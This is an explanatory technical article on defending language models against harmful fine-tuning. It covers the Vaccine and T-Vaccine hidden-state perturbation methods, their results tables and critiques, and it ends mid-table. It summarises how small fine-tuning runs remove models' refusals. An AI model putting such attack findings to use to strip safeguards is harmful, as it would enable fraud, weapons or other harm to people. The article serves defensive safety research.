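# Immunising language models against harmful fine-tuning by perturbing their hidden states

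## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and how a model can be trained against it in advance

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or burglary. This safety training changes the same adjustable numbers that store everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can train the model further can also undo the safety training. *Harmful fine-tuning* is further training, deliberate or accidental, that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. *Immunisation* is training that a developer does beforehand so that harmful fine-tuning fails or becomes harder. One family of immunisation methods works on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it turns a question into an answer. The developer disturbs or reshapes these vectors during training and teaches the model to answer safely despite the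 changes.

### Hidden states, loss and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes an answer one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a much-studied open model from Meta, has 32. For each token, the model keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to it. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it at that layer. Papers also call it an activation, a representation, a latent or a hidden embedding. Hidden states change with the prompt, but the *weights*, the numbers inside the layers, stay fixed once training ends.

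To train a model, the developer takes a prompt with a wanted answer and computes the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A forward pass through the layers computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the *gradient*, which is how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The optimiser then moves every weight slightly against its gradient. The backward pass also computes the gradient for the hidden states, which gives the direction in which a small change to a hidden state would raise the loss fastest. Many of the immunisation methods use this second gradient.

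Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) formulate it as a search for the change in weights that makes the dataset's target answers most probable. That objective does not distinguish harmful target answers from harmless ones.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a very common substitute that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many.

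### How little data it takes

In 2023, Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's own interface, for less than 20 US cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. A different set of ten examples, with no openly toxic content but written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect. The safety training that these few examples removed had used thousands or millions of data points.

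Newer models have the same weakness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained LoRA adapters for six models from four families on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The models refused between 91% and 100% of the harmful test prompts before the attack, and none refused more than 6% afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested more broadly, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with many training settings for each pairing. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost those abilities is of little use to an attacker. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which rates how useful a response is to a harmful request from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Larger models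 did no better in their preliminary runs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under harmful LoRA training.

Harmless data can also remove safety training, though less reliably. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 138 models on ordinary datasets, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It began to lay out a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, but still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. This dependence on the data probably explains why Huang, Hu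 and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, saw little damage from harmless data in their own demonstration. They used SST2, a set of film-review sentences that the model labels as positive or negative, and this task doesn't push a model towards carrying out instructions at length.

Fine-tuning preserves the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in a model's hidden states, but it can shift the state from which the model starts its answer. Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of request apart from each original model's hidden states, then applied it unaltered to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138 models, including those that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation between the two kinds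 of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened. In tests by Lee and colleagues, models that had never had safety training separated the prompts almost as well, which suggests that the surviving distinction comes from general pre-training and is not evidence that safety training has survived.

Lee and colleagues also overwrote the damaged model's hidden states at a single layer with those of the undamaged model. This restored refusals when the layer was at or beyond a certain depth, so hidden states carry what the attack destroys. But freezing every layer up to that depth did not protect refusals from a repeat of the attack with 100 examples, because training could still remove them by changing the remaining layers.

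### Who controls the later training

In the *fine-tuning service setting*, users upload data and the provider runs the fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on one defence for this setting, divides the process into an alignment stage, when the provider does the safety training, and a fine-tuning stage, when the provider trains the model on the user's data. The user controls only what is in that data. Some of it may be harmful, either because the user wants to break the model or because nobody checked it. The provider can filter the upload, choose the learning rate (the size of each training step), alter the training algorithm, or repair the model afterwards. Researchers usually assume the provider also has two datasets, one pairing harmful questions with refusals and the other pairing harmful questions with compliant answers. Huang and colleagues insist that the test is valid only if the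 second dataset does not overlap with the attacker's data.

Even when a provider controls fine-tuning, the main reason to immunise the model beforehand is that safety training at the alignment stage is done only once. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) points out that defences during or after fine-tuning add work to each customer's request. Repeating the safety training after every job could also make the model worse at the customer's task.

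In the *open-weight setting*, the attacker holds the weights and controls all later training, including the data, the number of steps, the learning rate and even the architecture. The defender can act only before release. This is a much harder test, and results from experiments that assume a fine-tuning service do not carry over to it. For example, Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 in their demonstration partly because a rate that small keeps fine-tuning from making the model much more harmful. A provider can impose that rate on every customer, but an attacker with the weights would simply raise it.

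OpenAI, whose product inspired much of this work, is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to a notice dated 8 May 2026 on *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to an OpenAI email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Microsoft has extended training on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for its current customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on its Foundry blog. Tessl, a software vendor, lists Google and Amazon among the companies that still sell managed fine-tuning.

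### What an immunised model has to do

Most papers in the field take their criteria, directly or loosely, from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024). The paper assumes an attacker who cannot afford to train a model from scratch and pays for every training step, and it sets four conditions.

The first is *resistance*. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold that the model must not cross. Under strong resistance, the model stays below the threshold however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, it eventually crosses, and the defender tries to maximise the number of steps this takes. For example, if someone trains a model on phishing emails, a strongly resistant model never learns to write a usable one, while a weakly resistant model might need 5,000 steps where an ordinary model needs 50. That delay helps only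 if the attacker runs out of money or patience first. Recent work still tends to achieve only weak resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a clear effect for its method, BECON, across several attack settings, but describes it as slowing harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

*Stability* requires the immunised model to do harmless tasks about as well as the original. A model that refused every prompt, even after fine-tuning on phishing emails, would resist the attack but would not be stable.

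*Generalisation* is necessary because the defender will not have the attacker's data. In-domain generalisation, the easier kind, means that a model immunised with one collection of abusive messages also resists training on another. Cross-domain generalisation means that it also resists training on a different kind of harmful data, such as questions about making poisons. Rosati and colleagues leave open how much cross-domain generalisation can realistically be expected.

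Finally, *trainability* means that harmless fine-tuning still works and takes roughly as many steps as it did before immunisation. For example, a hospital should be able to teach the model to turn clinical notes into tables. Rosati and colleagues treat this condition as optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected against attack, but they expect that people with innocent purposes would have a strong motive to remove the protection from such a model.

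The use of these terms has since changed somewhat. Huang and colleagues keep only resistance and stability. By stability they mean performance on the customer's task after fine-tuning, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call trainability. They measure resistance by the *harmful score*, the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model classifies as unsafe.

Much of the data for these tests comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji and colleagues, 2023). The dataset contains prompts written to provoke harmful answers and, as *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) describes it, records human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately for each prompt and response. In the demonstration by Huang and colleagues, BeaverTails supplied the safety-training examples, the harmful examples for the attack, and the moderation model that scored the result. Even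 if the safety-training and attack examples don't overlap, such an experiment can show only in-domain generalisation. Rosati and colleagues suggest a slightly harder test within the same dataset, leaving out a whole category, such as animal abuse, when immunising and then attacking with that category.

### The two-step problem

Many of the hidden-state methods follow a pattern that can be called *perturb-then-train*: find a change to the hidden states that would make the model unsafe, then update the weights so that the model stays safe under that change. Write h for the hidden states on a harmful prompt, δ for the change, w for the weights, and L for the loss on the safe answer, for instance a refusal to help rob a bank. The developer then tries to solve

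$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L(w,\,h+\delta)$$

The inner maximization looks for the change to the hidden states that makes the refusal least probable, among all changes no longer than ρ, the *perturbation bound*. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the refusal stays probable despite that change. Without a bound, training could not succeed, because a large enough change can turn any hidden state into any other. In some methods, the inner step instead looks for the change that makes a harmful answer most probable.

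*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024), the method covered in the next section, prepares a model for changes to its weights by perturbing its hidden states. The paper justifies this by showing that a change in a layer's weights also changes the hidden state passed to later layers. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes that matrix by ΔW, the new output is Wx + ΔWx. The layers above therefore receive the original hidden state plus an extra vector, ΔWx. A developer who trains the model to tolerate added vectors is therefore preparing it for fine-tuning without knowing what data will be used.

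The cheapest way to carry out the inner step uses a single gradient. For small changes the loss behaves almost like a straight slope, so that L(w, h + δ) is roughly L(w, h) plus the dot product of δ with the gradient g at h. The best δ of length ρ then points straight along the gradient:

$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

For a hidden state of only two numbers, with gradient (3, 4) and a bound of 0.5, the formula gives δ = (0.3, 0.4), which should raise the loss by about 2.5. A change of the same length at right angles to δ, (0.4, −0.3), would barely change the loss, which is why a computed perturbation raises the loss far more than a random one of equal size. Each training step now needs two forward and backward passes, one to find δ and one to compute the weight update with δ in place.

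The gradient changes as soon as the hidden state moves, so a single long step can miss the worst point. *Projected gradient descent* takes several short steps instead. After each step it recomputes the gradient at the new position, and whenever the total change grows longer than ρ, it shrinks the change back to length ρ (the projection). With K steps, the search takes K passes before the one that updates the weights. It usually finds a more damaging change than a single step does, and the developer has to decide whether training against that change is worth the extra computing time.

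These methods come from earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, with tiny alterations that make a classifier go wrong. The fast gradient sign method of 2014 found such alterations in one step, using only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes projected gradient descent as its multi-step variant. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) combined attack and defence in a single min-max problem of the kind above and trained networks on the worst inputs that the inner search could find. They supported alternating between the two problems with Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that, for smooth functions, a small enough step against the gradient at the exact inner maximum reduces the outer loss. In practice the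 search only gets close to the maximum, so the guarantee is approximate.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, a second precursor, applies the same two steps to the weights. It moves them to the nearby point where the loss is highest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights, so that training settles in regions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Huang and colleagues note that Vaccine resembles both adversarial training, which perturbs the input, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which perturbs the weights. Vaccine and related methods perturb the hidden states instead.

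The analogy with adversarial examples is imperfect because fine-tuning changes the network itself. Someone who attacks an image classifier with altered photographs leaves its weights fixed, but someone who fine-tunes a language model keeps changing them, including those that learned to tolerate the perturbation, so the resulting shift in hidden states can exceed ρ. A provider can limit that shift by keeping the learning rate low and the training short, but once the weights are public, only the attacker's budget limits it.

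## Vaccine: perturbing every layer during safety training

Vaccine grew out of a measurement of how far fine-tuning moves a model's hidden states. Huang and colleagues safety-trained Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on harmful prompts with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with different shares of harmful examples, and compared its hidden states on the original safety data before and after this fine-tuning. They called the straight-line distance between the two *embedding drift*. For example, a hidden state of two numbers that moves from (1, 2) to (4, 6) has drifted by 5. They measured drift at the output of each layer's attention module, the part that brings in information from other tokens.

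As the share of harmful data rose, so did the drift, the model's loss on the safety data and its harmful score. Huang and colleagues conjectured that the drift caused the other two increases. They suggested that a hidden state that has moved far enough no longer carries the right information about the prompt, so the model stops producing the refusal it had learned. They designed Vaccine to simulate this drift during alignment, so that the model would still refuse after later fine-tuning shifted its hidden states.

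### How a weight change becomes drift

When fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix W by ΔW, the extra vector ΔWx in the layer's output depends on the input x as well as on the weight change. Suppose that

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

An input of (10, 5) then picks up an extra (1, −1), and an input of (0, 5) picks up (0, −1). A single weight change therefore moves different tokens in different directions, so a developer can't prepare for it by training against one fixed shift.

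Only the lowest layer that fine-tuning changes still receives its original input. Higher up, the input itself has moved by some Δx, and the output becomes

$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\Delta x)=Wx+\Delta W\,x+W\,\Delta x+\Delta W\,\Delta x$$

The term WΔx is drift that comes from the layers below and passes through the layer's original weights. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this term to argue that a defence can't rely on keeping weight changes small, because the original weights can amplify this drift. Vaccine simulates both sources of drift by adding a vector at every layer and letting its effect carry through the layers above.

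### Dividing one perturbation among the layers

Write g_l for the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states at layer l, and δ_l for the vector that Vaccine adds there (Huang and colleagues write ε_l). For small additions, the loss L on the safe answer is approximately linear in all of them together:

$$L(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N)\approx L(0,\dots,0)+\sum_{l=1}^{N}\delta_l\cdot g_l$$

The perturbation bound ρ applies to all N layers jointly, so that the squared lengths of the δ_l may add up to at most ρ². If we join the layers' vectors end to end, the sum above is a single dot product between one long perturbation and one long gradient. As with a single hidden state, the best perturbation points along the gradient, so layer l receives

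$$\delta_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|(g_1,\dots,g_N)\|}$$

If a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the joined gradient has length √(9 + 16) = 5. With ρ = 2, the first layer receives a perturbation of length 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and the second a perturbation of length 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. Their squares, 1.44 and 2.56, add up to 4, which is ρ². Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10. Putting the whole perturbation into the second layer would give a rise of 8, and splitting it equally would give about 9.9.

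Because the layers share one bound, each layer of a deep model gets only a small part of it. If all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B had equal gradients, a bound of 2 would give each layer a perturbation of length 0.35. A later variant, T-Vaccine, concentrates the perturbation on a few layers.

Like any single-step search, this one can miss the most damaging perturbation. For example, it does not account for how a change at layer 1 alters the gradient at layer 2.

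### The two passes

Each training step runs as follows.

1. The program takes a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers, runs a forward and a backward pass, and records the gradient at every layer's hidden states. It does not touch the weights.
2. It computes δ_l for each layer with the formula above.
3. It attaches a *forward hook* to each layer, a small function that adds δ_l whenever the layer produces its output.
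4. It runs a second forward and backward pass on the same batch. This gives the gradient for the weights with the perturbation in place.
5. It removes the hooks, and the optimiser uses the new gradient to update the weights.

The core of this adds seven lines to a standard training program in the code that Huang and colleagues released. The perturbations disappear after each training step, so the finished model has no extra parts and runs at its usual speed. Vaccine uses the same kind of data as ordinary safety training, prompts with safe answers, and needs no examples of harmful answers.

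The second pass doubles the training time. On an A100 graphics processor, a step with Llama-2-7B took 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.37 for ordinary safety training. The alignment stage in this experiment has roughly 20,000 steps, so it takes about four hours instead of two, but the provider runs this stage only once. Memory use hardly changed (38.57 gigabytes, compared with 38.45).

Huang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (rank 8) instead of the full weights. After the alignment stage, they merged the adapter into the model and trained a new one on the customer's data. Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training was larger with separate adapters than with a single adapter for both stages. Its harmful score after the attack was 6.8 points lower with separate adapters (48.9 against 55.7) and 3.0 points lower with a single one (55.2 against 58.2).

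### The original experiment

For the alignment stage, Huang and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails paired with safe answers, going through the set 50 times. The simulated customer then uploaded 1,000 examples, 0 to 20% of them harmful examples from BeaverTails and the rest film reviews from SST2. The provider went through these 20 times, at a learning rate a hundred times smaller than in the alignment stage. The moderation model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 500 harmful prompts it had not seen.

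The last two columns of the table show how far each score rose above its own value with no harmful data.

| Harmful share | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Vaccine's lead | Rise, ordinary | Rise, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 6.2 | – | – |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 7.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 14.2 |

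Vaccine had the lower harmful score in every row, but most of its lead was there without any harmful data. It led by 6.2 points when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, and by an average of 6.8 points over the five rows. With 5% harmful data, the ordinary model's score rose by 4.0 points and the Vaccine model's by only 0.4, which does look like resistance. At 10% the two rises were nearly equal, and at 20% the Vaccine model's score rose more than the ordinary model's.

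A plausible reason for the lead in the first row is that perturbation during training made the model's refusals carry over better to prompts it had never seen. That would be a benefit, but a different one from immunisation. The lead could also be protection, if training on film reviews had damaged the ordinary model and spared the perturbed one. That seems unlikely, because Huang and colleagues found that harmless data alone did little to break the safety training in their tests.

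These differences are small relative to the noise. With 500 test prompts and scores near 50, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the paper has no error bars or repeated runs for the main comparison. Vaccine's lead at 5% is well outside that noise. Neither its lead at 20% nor the difference between the two rises at 20% is, so the results don't establish that Vaccine makes a model more vulnerable to heavy attacks. The table does show that Vaccine's advantage shrinks as the attack gets stronger.

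Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a second series, where they kept the harmful share at 5% and increased the size of the upload. Going from 500 to 2,500 examples raised the ordinary model's score by 11.8 points, from 49.6 to 61.4, and Vaccine's by 14.0, from 41.4 to 55.4. They acknowledge that the benefit diminishes at higher harmful shares, but reply that a provider's ordinary screening would more easily catch an upload with so much harmful content. That is a fair answer for a fine-tuning service, but it doesn't apply to open weights, which anyone can fine-tune without a provider screening the data.

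Both models also refused unreliably before any customer fine-tuning. At that point, the moderation model classed 43.8% of the Vaccine model's answers as unsafe. The commercial-grade chat models that Lee and colleagues attacked refused at least 91% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues started from the version of Llama-2 without Meta's own safety training and taught it to refuse with 2,000 examples. It is therefore hard to say how well their results would carry over to a model that refuses nearly all harmful prompts.

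The harmful score also has a weakness, because it counts useless answers as safe if they contain no harmful content. Llama-2-7B with no safety training scored 72.6 at first and only 34.2 after training on film reviews, lower than either safety-trained model. It had learned from the reviews to answer in one word. It answered "blind" when asked how to blind someone temporarily. Some of Vaccine's successes are also useless answers that were counted as safe. In one published example, the Vaccine model is asked about playing Russian roulette and gives directions for downloading a computer game.

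### Other tasks, and the cost to the customer

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other customer tasks, apparently with 5% harmful data, since the film-review scores match that setting.

| Customer's task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 52.8 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 52.6 | 41.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
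| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.4 | 65.0 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 67.8 | 54.0 | 43.1 | 44.2 |

Vaccine reduced accuracy on the customer's task by at most 1.8 points. For AlpacaEval, the accuracy columns give the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. Vaccine helped least on mathematics, where it lowered the harmful score by only 3.4 points. That task needed a larger dataset and 50 rounds of training instead of 20, which meant at least ten times as many steps as for the film reviews. The longer training probably explains the weaker protection, and researchers who later trained for longer found that Vaccine's protection failed.

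The gains on two other models were somewhat smaller. Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 50.2 to 44.6 on OPT-2.7B, an older and smaller model from Meta, and from 49.8 to 43.4 on Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama.

The tests also compared Vaccine with elastic weight consolidation, an older technique that a provider applies during customer fine-tuning. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier training. Its harmful score stayed at 50.6 regardless of the share of harmful data, which was lower than Vaccine's score when 20% of the data was harmful. But this was largely because it prevented the model from learning, and accuracy on school mathematics fell to 5.8%. The two methods can be combined because they act at different stages. Adding a moderate penalty to Vaccine lowered the harmful score on film reviews from 48.2 to 44.6, but also lowered accuracy from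 93.8% to 92.2%. On mathematics, the same combination did not lower the harmful score.

### Changing the size and direction of the perturbation

A developer's main choice is the perturbation bound. Huang and colleagues varied it over three orders of magnitude and recorded the loss on the safety data at the first and last steps of customer fine-tuning.

| ρ | Harmful score | Task accuracy | Safety-data loss, first step | Safety-data loss, last step |
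|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0040 | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 | 0.0041 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0047 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 | 0.0059 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 |

Vaccine has no measurable effect on the harmful score when the perturbation bound is 1 or lower. Above 1, larger perturbations make the model safer but worse at learning the customer's task. The example commands in the released code use a bound of 2. Raising it to 10 lowers the harmful score by another 4.8 points and accuracy by 4.6 points.

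Random noise worked much worse than the gradient as a perturbation. When Huang and colleagues replaced the computed vectors with Gaussian noise of variance 0.005, the harmful score was 56.0, compared with 49.0 for the gradient at ρ = 2, and accuracy was 73.8% instead of 93.6%. If that variance applies to each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, the noise has a length of about 4.5 at every layer, more than double the bound that Vaccine divides among all layers, so larger random changes did more damage to the model and gave less protection. Noise with variance 1 lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6%, no better than guessing whether a review is positive or negative. These results show that the direction of the perturbation matters, as the linear approximation predicts.

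The strangest result comes from a faster version, which applies the perturbation only on every τ-th step and trains normally in between.

| Method | Harmful score | Time per step, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 59.2 | 1 |
| Vaccine | 50.4 | 1.93 |
| Every 100 steps | 51.0 | 1.02 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 52.0 | 1.004 |
| Every 10,000 steps | 53.2 | 1.002 |
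| Every 20,000 steps | 58.8 | 1 |

Perturbing one step in a hundred kept almost all the benefit and added almost no computation, which Huang and colleagues call surprising. The result for perturbing once every 10,000 steps is harder to believe. Training lasted about 20,000 steps, so the perturbation can have been applied only about twice, yet the harmful score was 6.0 points lower than with ordinary training. It seems more likely that scores vary by several points between runs for reasons unrelated to Vaccine than that a couple of perturbed steps redirected the whole training run. Ordinary safety training scored 59.2 here and 55.2 in the main experiment, apparently under the same conditions. If scores vary that much between runs, much of the detail in these tables, including the differences between neighbouring rows, is uninformative.

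### Whether drift causes the loss of safety

Huang and colleagues support their conjecture with three observations. Drift increases with the share of harmful data. In the ordinary model, drift starts to rise around step 1,000 of customer fine-tuning, a little before the loss on the safety data does at about step 1,500. The Vaccine model, which ends up safer, also drifts less. All three observations would also hold if training on harmful examples separately caused both the drift and the loss of safety.

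Hidden states must be involved in one sense, because a model computes its answer from them, and the transplants by Lee and colleagues confirmed this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did a similar transplant with a Llama-3.1-8B model that had lost its refusals after training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. They measured the margin by which the model prefers a word that begins a refusal to one that begins a compliant answer. Replacing the final layer's hidden state with the original model's restored 96.9% of this margin, and putting the fine-tuned model's state into the original model turned its preference towards compliance. The result is less striking than the percentage suggests, because only a fixed rescaling and one matrix multiplication separate the final hidden state from the choice of the next word, so replacing that state nearly replaces the answer.

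The conjecture depends on a stronger claim, that the amount of movement determines how much safety a model loses. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Safety Anchor*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples and added a penalty on the distance between its hidden states and those of the safe model, across all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, the average drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Training on film reviews without the penalty moved the hidden states further than that. A model can therefore lose most of its safety while its average drift stays nearly constant, at a level below what harmless training produces. Lu and colleagues were making the case for a rival defence, and an average over layers could hide movement in a few of them, but their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that less drift means more safety.

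Weight changes show the same pattern. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares a fine-tuning run with random weight changes of the same size in every module. The fine-tuning run raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points, while two random changes moved it by 0.3 points, one up and one down.

The direction in which hidden states move seems to matter more than the distance. Among the 138 harmlessly fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues, even those that kept refusing had hidden states at the last token before the answer that moved by a median of 0.84 times the original distance between harmful and harmless requests. In the models that lost refusals, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests stayed where they were. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less of the original separation was left, with a rank correlation of −0.87 (−1 would be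 a perfect inverse relation). Within a given model, the requests it complied with were also the ones that had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

The timing is consistent with this directional movement helping to weaken refusals, though the evidence is correlational. In training runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation had fallen to half its original size after 25 of 200 steps, when compliance with harmful requests had made less than half of its eventual rise. The separation barely shrank afterwards. Cao and colleagues also tracked the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm, and found that it also became harder to read from the same token, somewhat more so in the models that lost refusals. Any fine-tuning would probably cause some of this movement at the position where an answer begins.

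In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise the drift studies, including Vaccine's, for measuring the size of drift but not its direction, and for looking only at the states before and after training. The first criticism is right, but the second is not quite fair to Huang and colleagues, who plotted drift over the course of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, on a harmless instruction dataset and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction that harmful training would take them. Most of this movement came early, when the model's safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. The rating then dropped below 1 while the movement was slowing down. So harm doesn't increase in proportion to how far the weights move, even when they move in a dangerous direction.

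Vaccine's table for ρ poses a further difficulty for the conjecture that drift raises the loss on the safety data and that this higher loss leads to harmful answers. The models with bounds of 0.01 and 1 had the same harmful score, 54.4, although the loss after fine-tuning was almost six times higher in one than in the other. Between bounds of 2 and 10, the loss went up and the harmful score went down. Even the model with the highest loss in the table, 0.0437, still gave a typical word-piece of its learned safe answers a probability of about 96%, yet it answered more than half of the new harmful prompts unsafely.

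The likely explanation is that the models had memorised the safety data after 50 passes through it. If so, loss and drift on those 2,000 prompts are weak evidence of how a model treats a prompt it has never seen. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* makes a similar point in theoretical terms. Holding hidden states still on a reference set constrains ΔWx only for the inputs x in that set, and the same ΔW can produce a large shift for a different input.

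Vaccine could still work, because under the approximation it uses, only the part of the drift along the gradient raises the loss. Vaccine trains against movement in that direction, which is why it did better than random noise. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much of the drift from real fine-tuning lies along the gradient, either on the safety data or on new prompts. That measurement would test the reasoning behind Vaccine better than total distance does.

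The layer at which hidden states drift also matters. Lu and colleagues propose a defence that penalises drift during customer fine-tuning, at one layer and on only eight harmful prompts. With 10% harmful data, applying the penalty at the final layer brought the harmful score down to 5.8. Applying it at layer 30 of 32 left the score at 55.9, and applying it at layer 2 left the score at 76.8, because training could still change all the layers above.

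## T-Vaccine: perturbing only the layers that harmful data affect most

Vaccine perturbs every layer of the model, but *Targeted Vaccine* reports that perturbing fewer layers works better. The developers of this variant, T-Vaccine, include Tiansheng Huang, Vaccine's first author. They applied Vaccine to Llama-2-7B and varied how many of the lowest layers they perturbed. The harmful score after an attack was 14.60 with about 20 of the 32 layers perturbed, compared with 23.75 when all 32 were.

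The T-Vaccine researchers concluded that the last layers have little to do with safety and that perturbing them weakens the defence. To find such layers without trying every combination, they measured the gradient of the loss on harmful answers with respect to each layer's hidden states. The gradients were smaller in the last ten layers than in the first 20, so they used gradient size to choose which layers to perturb.

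### How the algorithm chooses layers

Write L_harm for the loss on a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, and h_l for the hidden states at layer l. Each layer's score s_l is the length of its gradient, and dividing by the sum of all scores gives its sampling probability p_l:

$$s_l=\|\nabla_{h_l}L_{\text{harm}}\|,\qquad p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_{k}s_k}$$

A high score means a small change to that layer's hidden states could make the harmful answer much more or less likely. With the developers' usual settings, training runs as follows.

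1. Every 200 steps, the program runs a forward and a backward pass on harmful prompts with harmful answers and recomputes the probabilities.
2. At every step, it draws eight layers with these probabilities and freezes the rest.
3. It runs a first pass on harmful prompts with safe answers and computes the perturbation with Vaccine's formula, dividing the bound ρ among the eight drawn layers only.
4. It runs a second pass with the perturbation in place and updates the weights of those eight layers.

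The alignment stage has 4,000 steps, so the program computes the scores about 20 times. It uses the harmful answers only for scoring and never trains the model on them.

Suppose a model has four layers with scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the program draws two different layers at each step. On the first draw, their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Over both draws, the first layer is chosen in about 72% of steps and the fourth in about 23%. If the program draws the first and third layers, those two share the whole bound ρ, and the second and fourth get no perturbation and no update.

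Sampling therefore favours the high-scoring layers without excluding the others. This preference weakens as the program draws more layers per step and would disappear if the program drew all of them.

### Results

The developers safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000 examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews, with a varying share of harmful data. They compared T-Vaccine with Vaccine and with two methods that later sections cover: RepNoise, which turns the hidden states of harmful text into noise, and TAR, which simulates attacks on the weights. In the table, the columns headed by percentages give harmful scores at each share of harmful data.

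| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | Task accuracy at 10% | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
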